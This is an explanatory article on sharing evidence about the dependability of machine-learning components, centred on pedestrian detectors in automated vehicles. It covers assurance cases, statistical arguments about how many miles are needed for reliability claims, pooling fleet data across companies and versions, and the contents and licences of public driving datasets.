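# Shared evidence on the dependability of machine-learning components: datasets, benchmarks, failure records, incident reports and generic assurance cases

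## What the evidence must show, and the call to share it

A machine-learning component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples are the pedestrian detector in a car and the language model behind a chat service. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a component, such as a regulator, an insurer or an engineer at another company, needs to know what data it was trained on, how it scores on standard tests, and how often and how badly it has failed in use. They also need an argument that connects this evidence. The company that built the component holds most of this material. In 2019 a group of safety engineers in London called for developers and researchers to share it.

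### A pedestrian detector as the example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) made almost everything about a pedestrian detector public: the code, 185 gigabytes of annotated images and the full safety argument. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the learned component checks whether the part of the camera image where the radar found the object shows a pedestrian. A second check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If a pedestrian is on a collision course, the car brakes at full power.

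The detector can miss a pedestrian, which may well kill someone, although the driver can still brake. It can also trigger braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The developers call this ghost braking. It can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

Dependability is the degree to which people can justifiably trust a system. It covers reliability, safety, availability and security, which can conflict. For example, a detector that triggers braking for every shadow misses few pedestrians but endangers the vehicles behind. A failure is an event in which the system's behaviour departs from its requirements, so the requirements must be written down before anyone can count failures. SMIRK's requirements allow the learned component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A single miss need not matter, because the camera delivers ten images a second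 and a pedestrian four seconds away appears in about forty of them. A separate requirement is that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the component misses each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

Misses in successive images are not independent, because a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce five in a row less than twice in a million runs of five images. A miss rate per image therefore does not give a miss rate per pedestrian, let alone per mile.

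A rate for the component also doesn't translate directly into one for the car. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that developers set safety requirements for the whole vehicle and performance requirements for the detector, but often leave out the argument that should connect them. SMIRK's developers followed a method for building such arguments, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It gives a sample requirement that the component, at 50 metres from a crossing, must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. How demanding that requirement has to be depends on what else would catch a mistake, such as a second sensor or an attentive driver.

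Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time, distance or number of uses under stated conditions. Estimating it requires a count of failures and a measure of exposure, or chances to fail, such as miles driven, hours in service or pedestrians met. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a fleet of automated vehicles that covers more miles or meets harder traffic has more opportunities to produce a reportable event, so a count of events alone reflects the scale and conditions of use as well as the system's behaviour.

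Driving conditions matter as much as the distance driven. An operational profile describes how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night (invented figures). It would miss about two in every thousand overall in a fleet that encounters 5% of its pedestrians at night, but nearly nine in a fleet that encounters 40% of them at night. The profile is more specific than the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in. SMIRK's domain is country roads; its profile would also have to give the share of pedestrians who walk there after dark.

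### Why training weakens the usual grounds for trust

Engineers ordinarily trust safety-critical software because they can trace the code back to hazards. They turn each hazard into a safety requirement, refine the requirement into a specification, and check the code against the specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how much of this process still applies when the software is a trained model, based on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions.

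The chain breaks at the specification, because nobody can write complete rules for what counts as a pedestrian. Developers use examples instead. But the images in a training set are only some of the inputs that a complete specification would cover, and there is no guarantee that they represent the rest, including those nobody has yet seen.

Salay and Czarnecki scored the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each, to measure how many still apply to machine learning. Without a specification, about half of the methods no longer apply. With a specification but a model whose inner workings people cannot interpret, almost all of the testing methods still apply, but about three quarters of the verification methods do not. A pedestrian detector built on a neural network has both problems, and they gave no score for that combination.

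Those scores describe one standard as it stood in 2018, and standards have changed since. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a camera or an algorithm is not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends that developers derive safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the input space and weaknesses found in operation. This gives engineers a process, but still no definition of a pedestrian. The gap is wider for newer components. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both standards incomplete for language models in vehicles.

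When there is no specification, the training data take its place. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes them as an implicit and mathematically imprecise specification. Flaws in the data can then end up in the behaviour. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. A model can learn to rely on incidental details of the images, and conditions can change after deployment so that the data no longer match them. SMIRK's developers, who trained on simulated images, warn in particular about the negative examples, the objects that the detector has to learn to ignore.

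Retraining adds another difficulty. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a loop in which developers gather data, train a model, verify it and deploy it, then use data from operation to train the next one. Each pass can change the component's behaviour in ways that no engineer directly specified. A million miles on one version therefore support a claim about the next only if someone can show that the two behave alike in the respects that matter. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that an evaluation of any AI system holds for one version in one setting, and that evaluators have to revisit it after an update.

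### The call of 2019

In safety engineering, a claim is an assertion about a system, for example that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 on rural roads by day. Evidence is material that supports or undermines the claim, such as test results, an analysis of the code or a driving record. An argument is the reasoning that links the two, for example that the test drives took place on roads like those the car will use. An assurance case combines many claims, arguments and evidence into a structured justification that a system has a stated property in a stated use.

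In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Gareth Fletcher used this scheme to look for gaps. All four worked at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and Bloomfield also worked at City, University of London. They outlined an assurance case for an experimental self-driving vehicle, from claims about the vehicle in its social setting down to claims about its learned parts, and asked what evidence anyone could supply for those claims.

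Much of the evidence they found was weak. Mathematical proof works only for properties that can be stated mathematically, and for image classifiers the most widely used property was pointwise robustness: the label of an image x must stay the same for every image within a small distance η of x. They thought this gave little assurance, because nobody knows how to choose a meaningful η, nobody can list all the images that a car will meet, and an attacker can simply cover a stop sign. They also doubted that road trials alone would be enough, especially when security threats are considered. Conventional analysis did better on the ordinary code around a network. In YOLO, a widely used open-source object detector, it found memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. These findings are useful, but they don't show whether the network recognises pedestrians.

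In their closing paragraphs, they wrote that the field needed a stronger evidence base on the dependability of machine-learning components. They saw "common good" in sharing data on algorithms, training data, benchmarks, reliability growth and incidents. Reliability growth is the fall in the failure rate as developers find and fix faults over successive versions. The data should be shared "in sufficient detail for independent analysis and research". They hoped to contribute curated data (cleaned, documented and versioned so that outsiders can use them), generic assurance cases that others could adapt, and the detailed report behind the article.

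The list omits exposure and operational profile. Calculating an incident rate requires the miles driven as well as the incident file, and predicting one from a benchmark score requires an operational profile. Whether the article calls for this information therefore depends on how readers interpret "sufficient detail", which it does not define.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) is the detailed report promised in the 2019 article, and anyone may use it with acknowledgement. The project, known as TIGARS, brought together Adelard, City, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company Witz. According to Adelard's *TIGARS* page, the partners ran trials on an experimental vehicle and on a Donkey car, a small radio-controlled model, and published their results as short topic notes with longer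 supporting papers. Adelard has since worked on assurance templates in a project for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, and other researchers have set up DR-AIR, a repository for AI reliability data.

In a recommendation to policymakers, the report calls the sharing of information, including assurance information, "a major concern", and says that suitable policies can give manufacturers and operators an incentive to join a transparent regime of evaluation. The article's argument for sharing was about research, while the report's is about vehicles from different makers, which meet on the road and form a larger system that nobody controls. Harm can follow even if every maker means well. The report adds that suppliers update learned components with effects that the vehicle's developers do not know, so even the company that sells the car may lack the evidence.

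The report calls for transparency balanced against security, intellectual property and privacy, not for full disclosure. It sketches a platform that would store assurance data online and grant access according to each party's authority. The platform was only a plan in 2020. The recommendation is an engineering judgement, because TIGARS did not test whether incentives would lead manufacturers to share.

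### Why outsiders need the data

A developer's test report can be honest and still prove little, because the developer chose the metric, the test conditions and what to disclose. SMIRK shows how much such choices can matter. Its performance requirements apply only to objects that the radar has already detected, so a pedestrian the radar misses is not counted in the camera component's miss rate, even if the car hits them. The targets cover only people on or close to the road, and all the testing took place in a simulator. Borg and colleagues add that the formula they used to pick the best model encodes essential trade-offs that a project team has to agree on. Because they disclosed all this, a sceptic can download the material and recalculate the miss rate with a different denominator, which nobody outside the company can do for a closed commercial detector.

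The same holds for the largest AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that these companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that do independent evaluation, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but others describe a similar arrangement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evaluators without commercial or contractual ties to developers help make risk assessments trustworthy.

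The people most independent of a developer usually know least about its system. Lin and colleagues are right not to conclude that an operator's own analysis is worthless. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because it knew its own mileage, which public crash databases alone could not have made possible. Outsiders need enough of the same data to repeat the calculation and vary its assumptions. Giving access to a select few does not meet that need. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what such evaluators may publish.

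For the pedestrian detector, the main kinds of evidence answer different questions and sit in different hands:

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience (failures and exposure) | How often does the detector fail in real use? | The operator |
| Training and test datasets | Which people, places and conditions did it learn from? | The developer; some research datasets are public |
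| Benchmark scores | How does it compare with other detectors on the same images? | Benchmark organisers and developers; many scores are public |
| Experiments that provoke failures | Which inputs or faults make it fail? | The team that ran them |
| Failure records over successive versions | Does the failure rate fall as developers fix faults? | The developer; regulators publish some test-driving records |
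| Crash and incident reports | What harm has occurred, and in what circumstances? | The operator; regulators and public databases hold part |
| Assurance cases | Why should anyone accept that the evidence is enough? | The developer; a few, such as SMIRK's, are public |

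## How much operating experience a reliability claim needs

Operating experience is the most direct evidence of reliability, because any failures happened to the real system in real use. The calculation is simplest when there have been no failures, and this case also gives the minimum amount of driving needed to support a reliability claim based on driving alone.

### A record without failures

Suppose a fleet of automated vehicles has driven n miles and nobody has died. Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile. If p is the same for every mile, and events in one mile do not affect the next, the probability of n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim that the rate is at most p, an assessor asks for enough miles that a more dangerous fleet would have had only a small chance, α, of completing them without a death:

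e^(−pn) ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

With α at 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the number of failure-free miles the fleet needs is about 3 divided by the failure rate it wants to claim. To claim one failure per 1,000 miles, it needs about 3,000 failure-free miles. The formula also works for hours of service or pedestrians encountered.

Statisticians call 1 − α the confidence level. A confidence level of 95% means that a fleet less reliable than claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, which is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true.

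Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing ln(20) by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, which supports a 95% upper bound on its death rate of more than 200 times the human rate.

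The mileage needed depends heavily on the kind of failure and the confidence required. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the figure for deaths falls to 64 million miles, and at 99% it rises to 422 million.

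With 2,000 cars driving at the same pace, collecting the evidence would take under eight months. But a fleet of that size is already a commercial service, so the decision to put the cars on the road would have been made before the evidence was available.

### After a death

A fleet that drives this far will probably kill someone. If the assessor allows one death, the condition becomes e^(−pn)(1 + pn) ≤ α, and the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths raises it to about 578 million.

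The assessor has to fix the number of permitted deaths in advance. Suppose a company passes if its fleet drives 275 million miles without a death or, failing that, 435 million miles with exactly one. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and every further extension would raise that chance.

Showing that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If they are in fact 20% safer, showing that they are safer at all takes about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's method. Estimating their death rate to within 20%, when it is close to the human rate, takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations in the billions use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock use that approximation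 only when they expect more than 30 failures, and the expected number over 5 billion miles is about 43. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.

All these figures assume a constant rate and independent miles. Real deaths fit the second assumption imperfectly, since one crash can kill several people.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

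Aviation engineers met the same problem decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it first failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. The requirement is reasonable because even a rate of one failure per billion hours leaves about a one in ten chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates.

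They also give a rule of thumb for an observer who knows only the test record. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The chance of another t hours without failure is therefore one half, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

Butler and Finelli looked at several ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that just finding the last fault before the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to run several versions of a program and let them vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two should fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson ran 27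 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. For example, two neural networks that process camera images may well both miss a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge.

Faster testing works where the system receives inputs infrequently and a computer can run each test quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a day could reach the target in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. SMIRK's camera, by contrast, delivers ten images a second.

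None of this rules out statistical testing for modest targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends such testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set any universal numerical limit. They add that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now whether the simulator and the check on its outputs can be trusted.

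### Conservative Bayesian inference

Very strong claims therefore need evidence from outside the test, which Bayesian statistics can include. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the driving record to obtain a posterior. The posterior gives the probability that the fleet meets the claim, which a confidence level does not.

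The prior is hard to choose. Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible death rate, so assessors tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve. That choice would matter little if there were plenty of failure data, but with at most one death it can determine the answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states two beliefs about the unknown death rate X:

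Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ L) = 1

Here ε is the engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and θ is the probability, before any road testing, that the developers have achieved it. L is the lowest death rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set L at 10^(−15) deaths per mile.

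Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that X is at most p, the rate to be claimed. The proof first shows that any prior can be reduced to three points, below ε, between ε and p, and above p, without changing the posterior probability of the claim. Moving the middle probability to the point above p always makes the result worse, which leaves two points. One is a good rate x₁, between L and ε, with probability θ. The other is a bad rate x₂, at or above p, with probability 1 − θ. After k deaths in n miles, and for any p above ε, the theorem guarantees that

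Pr(X ≤ p | k, n) ≥ θA / (θA + (1 − θ)B)

where A = x₁^k (1 − x₁)^(n−k) and B = x₂^k (1 − x₂)^(n−k)

A and B measure how well the good rate x₁ and the bad rate x₂ explain the driving record. If nobody has died, the worst case for x₁ is ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The worst case for x₂ is just above p, where a fleet that misses the target is hardest to distinguish from one that meets it.

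Zhao and colleagues took the death rate of human drivers as the claim and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who is 90% sure that the developers have met the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The table also gives figures for an assessor who is 50% sure and for a record with one death, calculated with the same formulas.

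| Prior belief that the fleet is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| None stated (Kalra and Paddock's method) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

The second row needs fewer miles almost entirely because of the prior. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need none. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor's only stated belief about rates below ε is the floor.

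A single death reverses the advantage because the worst x₁ then drops to the floor L. A fleet that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the developers reached their goal. The floor now matters a great deal, and raising L from 10^(−15) to 10^(−12) would cut the 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. Zhao and colleagues defend the high figures as protection against unwitting optimism. That is reasonable for a regulator, but a developer could fairly reply that hardly anyone who believes a car is 100 times safer than a human driver believes it is ten million times safer. Evidence that ruled out such extremely low rates would reduce the mileage needed.

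### Where the prior belief comes from

Being 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver requires strong evidence if the car has not yet driven anywhere. Zhao and colleagues would look for much of that evidence in safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and are simple enough for conventional verification, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop. SMIRK's radar cannot provide this protection when the learned detector misses a pedestrian, because the car brakes only if the detector confirms what the radar has found. Even a verified monitor may work less well than expected if the learned component fails in situations that the designers did not anticipate.

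Simulation can add support, as can the record of how many similar systems, verified in the same way, proved free of dangerous faults in long use. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article gives a simple formula for using such a record. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects would give 90%.

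But a success here means a fleet 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing this for one fleet from mileage alone would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, and the argument needs eight such fleets. The history therefore has to record something easier to observe, such as the faults found in verified subsystems after release. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such evidence, for instance on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They called for a collective effort to gather it and for ways to counter market incentives for secrecy.

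An outsider who knows only a fleet's mileage and deaths cannot check θ. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that third-party assessors often lack information about how the vehicles learn. To check θ, they would need the safety subsystem's requirements and verification results, the faults found in it later, and comparisons between simulated and real driving. Without these, no public evidence can settle a dispute between a company that puts θ at 90% and a sceptic who puts it at 10%, although their estimates of the driving needed differ by about 400 million miles.

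### Adding fleets together

Companies could reach the required mileage sooner by sharing data. Suppose five companies have each driven 55 million miles without a death. Each company alone can claim with 95% confidence only that its death rate is below 5.4 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. Their combined total is 275 million miles, which is Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The sum supports a claim about the average of the five fleets, but it supports the same claim about each fleet only if their miles are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a mile from one fleet for a mile from another would not change the chance of a death. Suppose four fleets have a rate of 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and the fifth has a rate of 4.65. Their average is 1.09, so they are exactly as likely to produce the combined record of no deaths as five fleets at the human rate, but passengers of the fifth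 company would face more than four times the human risk. The average might be acceptable to a regulator interested in the industry as a whole, but an insurer of the fifth company should not rely on it.

Not knowing which fleet is worst does not justify treating the fleets as alike. Littlewood and Strigini identify two sources of error when engineers argue from similar products: the sample may not represent its population, and the new product may not belong to that population. They wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed. Learned components make the comparison harder, since two networks with the same architecture can behave differently after training on different data.

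Companies can also bias the pool by choosing when to join. If ten fleets each drive 55 million miles at exactly the human death rate, five or six of them will have no deaths, by luck. If five of those fleets volunteered their records, they would appear to have passed the 275-million-mile test, but only because the fleets with deaths were left out. Companies have to join before anyone knows the results, and the pool has to keep the fleets that do badly.

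To justify adding the miles, each company would have to disclose the date of every update and break down its mileage by software version, sensor set, road type, speed, weather and time of day. It would also have to say when a safety driver was on board, because a driver who intervenes can prevent a death that the system would have caused. All five would need the same rule for which deaths count, including those where another driver was at fault.

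Deaths are too rare to test whether the fleets are alike, but injuries are common enough. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, each fleet would have about 42, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have about 85. Similar injury rates under similar conditions would be evidence for pooling, but not proof, because a fleet could be good at avoiding minor collisions in town but poor at avoiding rare ones at high speed.

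The human benchmark also has to match the roads and vehicles the claim covers. The figure of 1.09 covers all American roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times higher. Leaving motorcycles out lowers the benchmark and raises the required mileage. Five fleets that all drive in dry, sunny cities may be exchangeable and still provide little evidence about driving in snow.

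### What an update does to the record

Even one company's miles may not be exchangeable over time, because the company keeps changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a month and receives an update every month. If only the current version's miles count, they can never support a claim that the death rate is below about 60 per 100 million miles, which is about 55 times the human rate.

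Littlewood and Strigini explained that engineers cannot assume a repair helps, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may make the system. They thought only long use without a failure could rule out such a fault. After a death, a company that leaves its system unchanged needs many more miles to restore its reliability claim. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that if the company redesigns the system instead, the earlier miles may no longer count.

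One reply is that the safety subsystem largely determines how often people die and stays the same while the learned part changes, so the overall fatality rate remains roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation, because every change to the learned part also changes the failures that the subsystem has to catch. Another reply comes from conventional engineering, where designers improve a product in small steps and test each redesigned part by itself. This works when the parts are separable, but retraining a network can alter its behaviour on any input, so there may be no separate part to test.

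Extrapolating from past improvement provides even weaker support for a reliability claim. The 2019 paper forecast disengagements of Waymo's test cars, which are occasions when control passed to the human driver. But it rejected such forecasts as a basis for safety claims because the latest update may have broken the trend.

The most useful reply, from Zhao and colleagues in 2020, is to quantify the doubt with φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that its 90% prior required. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no miles of its own. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the strong prior belief applied to the old version, and the assessor has only the comparison as evidence for the new one. The same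 calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

Past a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version increase the mileage the new version needs. An extremely long failure-free record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, so the assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the new one is worse.

With 99% confidence that an update isn't harmful, a large fleet could support its reliability claim again within weeks of the update, but that confidence needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulator runs before release, libraries of regression tests (old test cases that every new version must pass again) and restrictions on how the network may learn. A record of harmless updates would also help, though by Littlewood and Strigini's formula it would take 98 of them, with no harmful ones, to reach 99%. Deaths are too rare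 to show which updates were harmful, so developers would have to judge that from failures that happen more often than deaths, recorded separately for each version along with its mileage. Outsiders would need the same records to check those judgments.

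## What published datasets show about a trained component

Failure records for each software version show how a component behaved, but an assessor needs the training data to see what it learned from. These data stand in for a specification. "Sharing data" can mean publishing a dataset for researchers, the data that trained a component in use, or only a description of those data.

Research datasets are easy to find, but developers hardly ever publish the data behind a component in use. SMIRK's developers published theirs, though SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Descriptions of datasets range from voluntary datasheets to summaries that the law requires.

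### Research datasets and the systems behind them

Academic researchers had only a few small driving datasets until about 2018, when companies began to release their own, according to *This is the next step on the road to a safe self-driving future*, a 2019 World Economic Forum article by the data company Deepen AI. Deepen AI wanted companies to share scenarios as well, and was setting up a brokerage through which they could do so. A scenario describes a situation, such as one car cutting off another at a certain speed in heavy rain, and reveals little about a company's technology.

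The Waymo Open Dataset is among the best known of these releases. It has a Perception part for detecting objects, a Motion part for predicting what other road users will do, and an End-to-End part for models that turn camera images directly into a driving path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo selected the End-to-End part from its driving logs. *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* describes a much larger collection released by the chip maker NVIDIA.

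Several datasets from 2026 cover kinds of driving that earlier ones covered poorly. *TruckDrive* (2026) records heavy trucks on highways, and *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) adds difficult roads. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of mostly unusual situations.

| Dataset | Contents | Kind of driving |
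|---|---|---|
| Waymo Perception | 2,030 segments of 20 seconds, with labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs | Varied places and conditions in six American cities |
| Waymo Motion | 103,354 segments (574 hours), with the paths of road users and maps | Interactions such as merges and unprotected turns |
| Waymo End-to-End (Xu and colleagues) | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds from eight cameras | Rare and difficult situations |
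| NVIDIA Physical AI | 306,152 clips (1,700 hours) | Driving in 25 countries |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of nine seconds | Bad weather, construction zones, accidents, overtaking |
| *TruckDrive* | 3,828 sequences (475,000 frames) | Highway driving over two years |
| Boreas Road Trip | 60 sequences (643 km) | Nine routes, each driven several times |

Outsiders cannot use any of these datasets to find out what data the software in a particular car on the road was trained on. Waymo says its release is only a fraction of the data it uses to train the software in its taxis. The release also mixes human and software driving without marking which is which. Waymo therefore warns in its *FAQ* that nobody can use the release to judge how any real vehicle performs.

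NVIDIA claims a closer connection between its published data and its models. *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the collection as data "used to build NVIDIA physical AI", and NVIDIA says elsewhere that the data are used to develop Alpamayo, an openly available driving model with 10 billion parameters. This is useful for studying Alpamayo, but an insurer of a car with NVIDIA software would still have to find out which clips NVIDIA used to train the version in that car.

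### What the licences permit

Waymo's licence (2025) allows its data to be used for research, teaching, publication and personal experiments, including published benchmark results. It forbids using the data, or a model trained on them, in operating a vehicle. The ban covers even a prototype detector for a test track, which Waymo gives as an example of unacceptable use. The licence also excludes purposes "directed towards litigation, licensing, or enforcement, even in part", so a lawyer or an investigator with a case against an operator could not rely on it to use the data.

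NVIDIA's terms are nearly the opposite. They let users develop automated vehicles, but only inside their own organisation and with NVIDIA technology. They treat benchmark results relating to the dataset as confidential, which rules out much independent analysis. Users may not help a public authority enforce any rules, or label anyone's age, gender or ethnicity. The ban on labelling protects the people in the images, but it also prevents researchers from checking whether a detector misses children more often than adults.

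NVIDIA describes these terms inconsistently. *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* calls the collection open-source. The NCore page allows commercial and non-commercial use, but NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, a set of extra annotations released under an agreement of the same name, describes that agreement as a non-commercial research licence. A researcher who wants to publish a critical result would be wise to ask NVIDIA first.

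### How many pedestrians a night-time test needs

In a set of reusable safety arguments written for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say that an assessor who has permission to use a dataset should ask whether there are enough data, whether they are diverse enough, whether anyone has validated them, and whether they contain the relevant features. One of the doubts they raise amounts to a fifth question, whether the data match the application.

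Whether a dataset is large enough depends on how many examples it has of the smallest group about which someone wants to make a claim. For example, SMIRK's limit for missed pedestrians at night is 7%. By the failure-free formula, an assessor could be 95% confident that a detector meets this limit if it detected 43 pedestrians at night without a miss. But a detector that misses only 3.5%, half the limit, would miss at least one of the 43 about four times in five, so the test would usually reject it.

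A fairer test uses more pedestrians and allows some misses. If it uses 300 pedestrians and allows at most 13 misses, a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians passes about 4% of the time, and one that misses 3.5% passes about 83% of the time. To estimate the miss rate itself to within one percentage point either way, the assessor needs about 750 pedestrians if the true rate is near 2%.

These numbers refer to different people, not to SMIRK's forty or so images of each person, because misses in successive images are not independent. If there are m images per person and the detector's errors on any two of them have correlation ρ, the images are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, forty images are equivalent to about two. At forty images per person, a test set with 12,000 images of pedestrians at night may show only 300 people.

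If 5% of the pedestrians in a randomly collected test set appear at night, the set needs 6,000 pedestrians to include 300 at night. A separate claim about children at night, or about rain at night, needs a few hundred examples of its own.

Published test sets can fall well short of this. KITScenes LongTail has 400 test scenarios, and daytime recordings make up 88% of the whole dataset. If the test set has the same share, about 48 of its scenarios take place at night. The dataset is meant for driving models, not pedestrian detectors, but if each night scenario contained one pedestrian, detecting all 48 would show only that the miss rate is below about 6%. A single miss would raise that bound to 9.5%, above SMIRK's limit.

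### Diversity, relevant features and match

An assessor can test a dataset's diversity by listing the conditions in the operational design domain, counting the examples of each combination, and looking for combinations with no examples. Developers often fill these gaps by deliberately collecting rare situations. Xu and colleagues used software to search 6.39 million miles of driving logs for construction zones, animals on the road, cars cutting in and similar events. The software kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving.

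A dataset like this is good for finding weaknesses but is of little use for estimating how often a car will fail. Suppose a driving model fails once in ten of these rare miles and once in 10,000 ordinary ones (invented figures). Over 100,000 miles, about 30 of them rare, the rare situations would cause about three failures and ordinary driving about ten. Testing only on the rare segments would show a failure every ten miles and miss the ordinary driving where most failures occur.

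The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes that each dataset divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. An assessor could then calculate the risk for different mixtures of scenarios, including the mixture found where the component is used. The National Academies find that public datasets exist for very few safety-critical applications and want many more.

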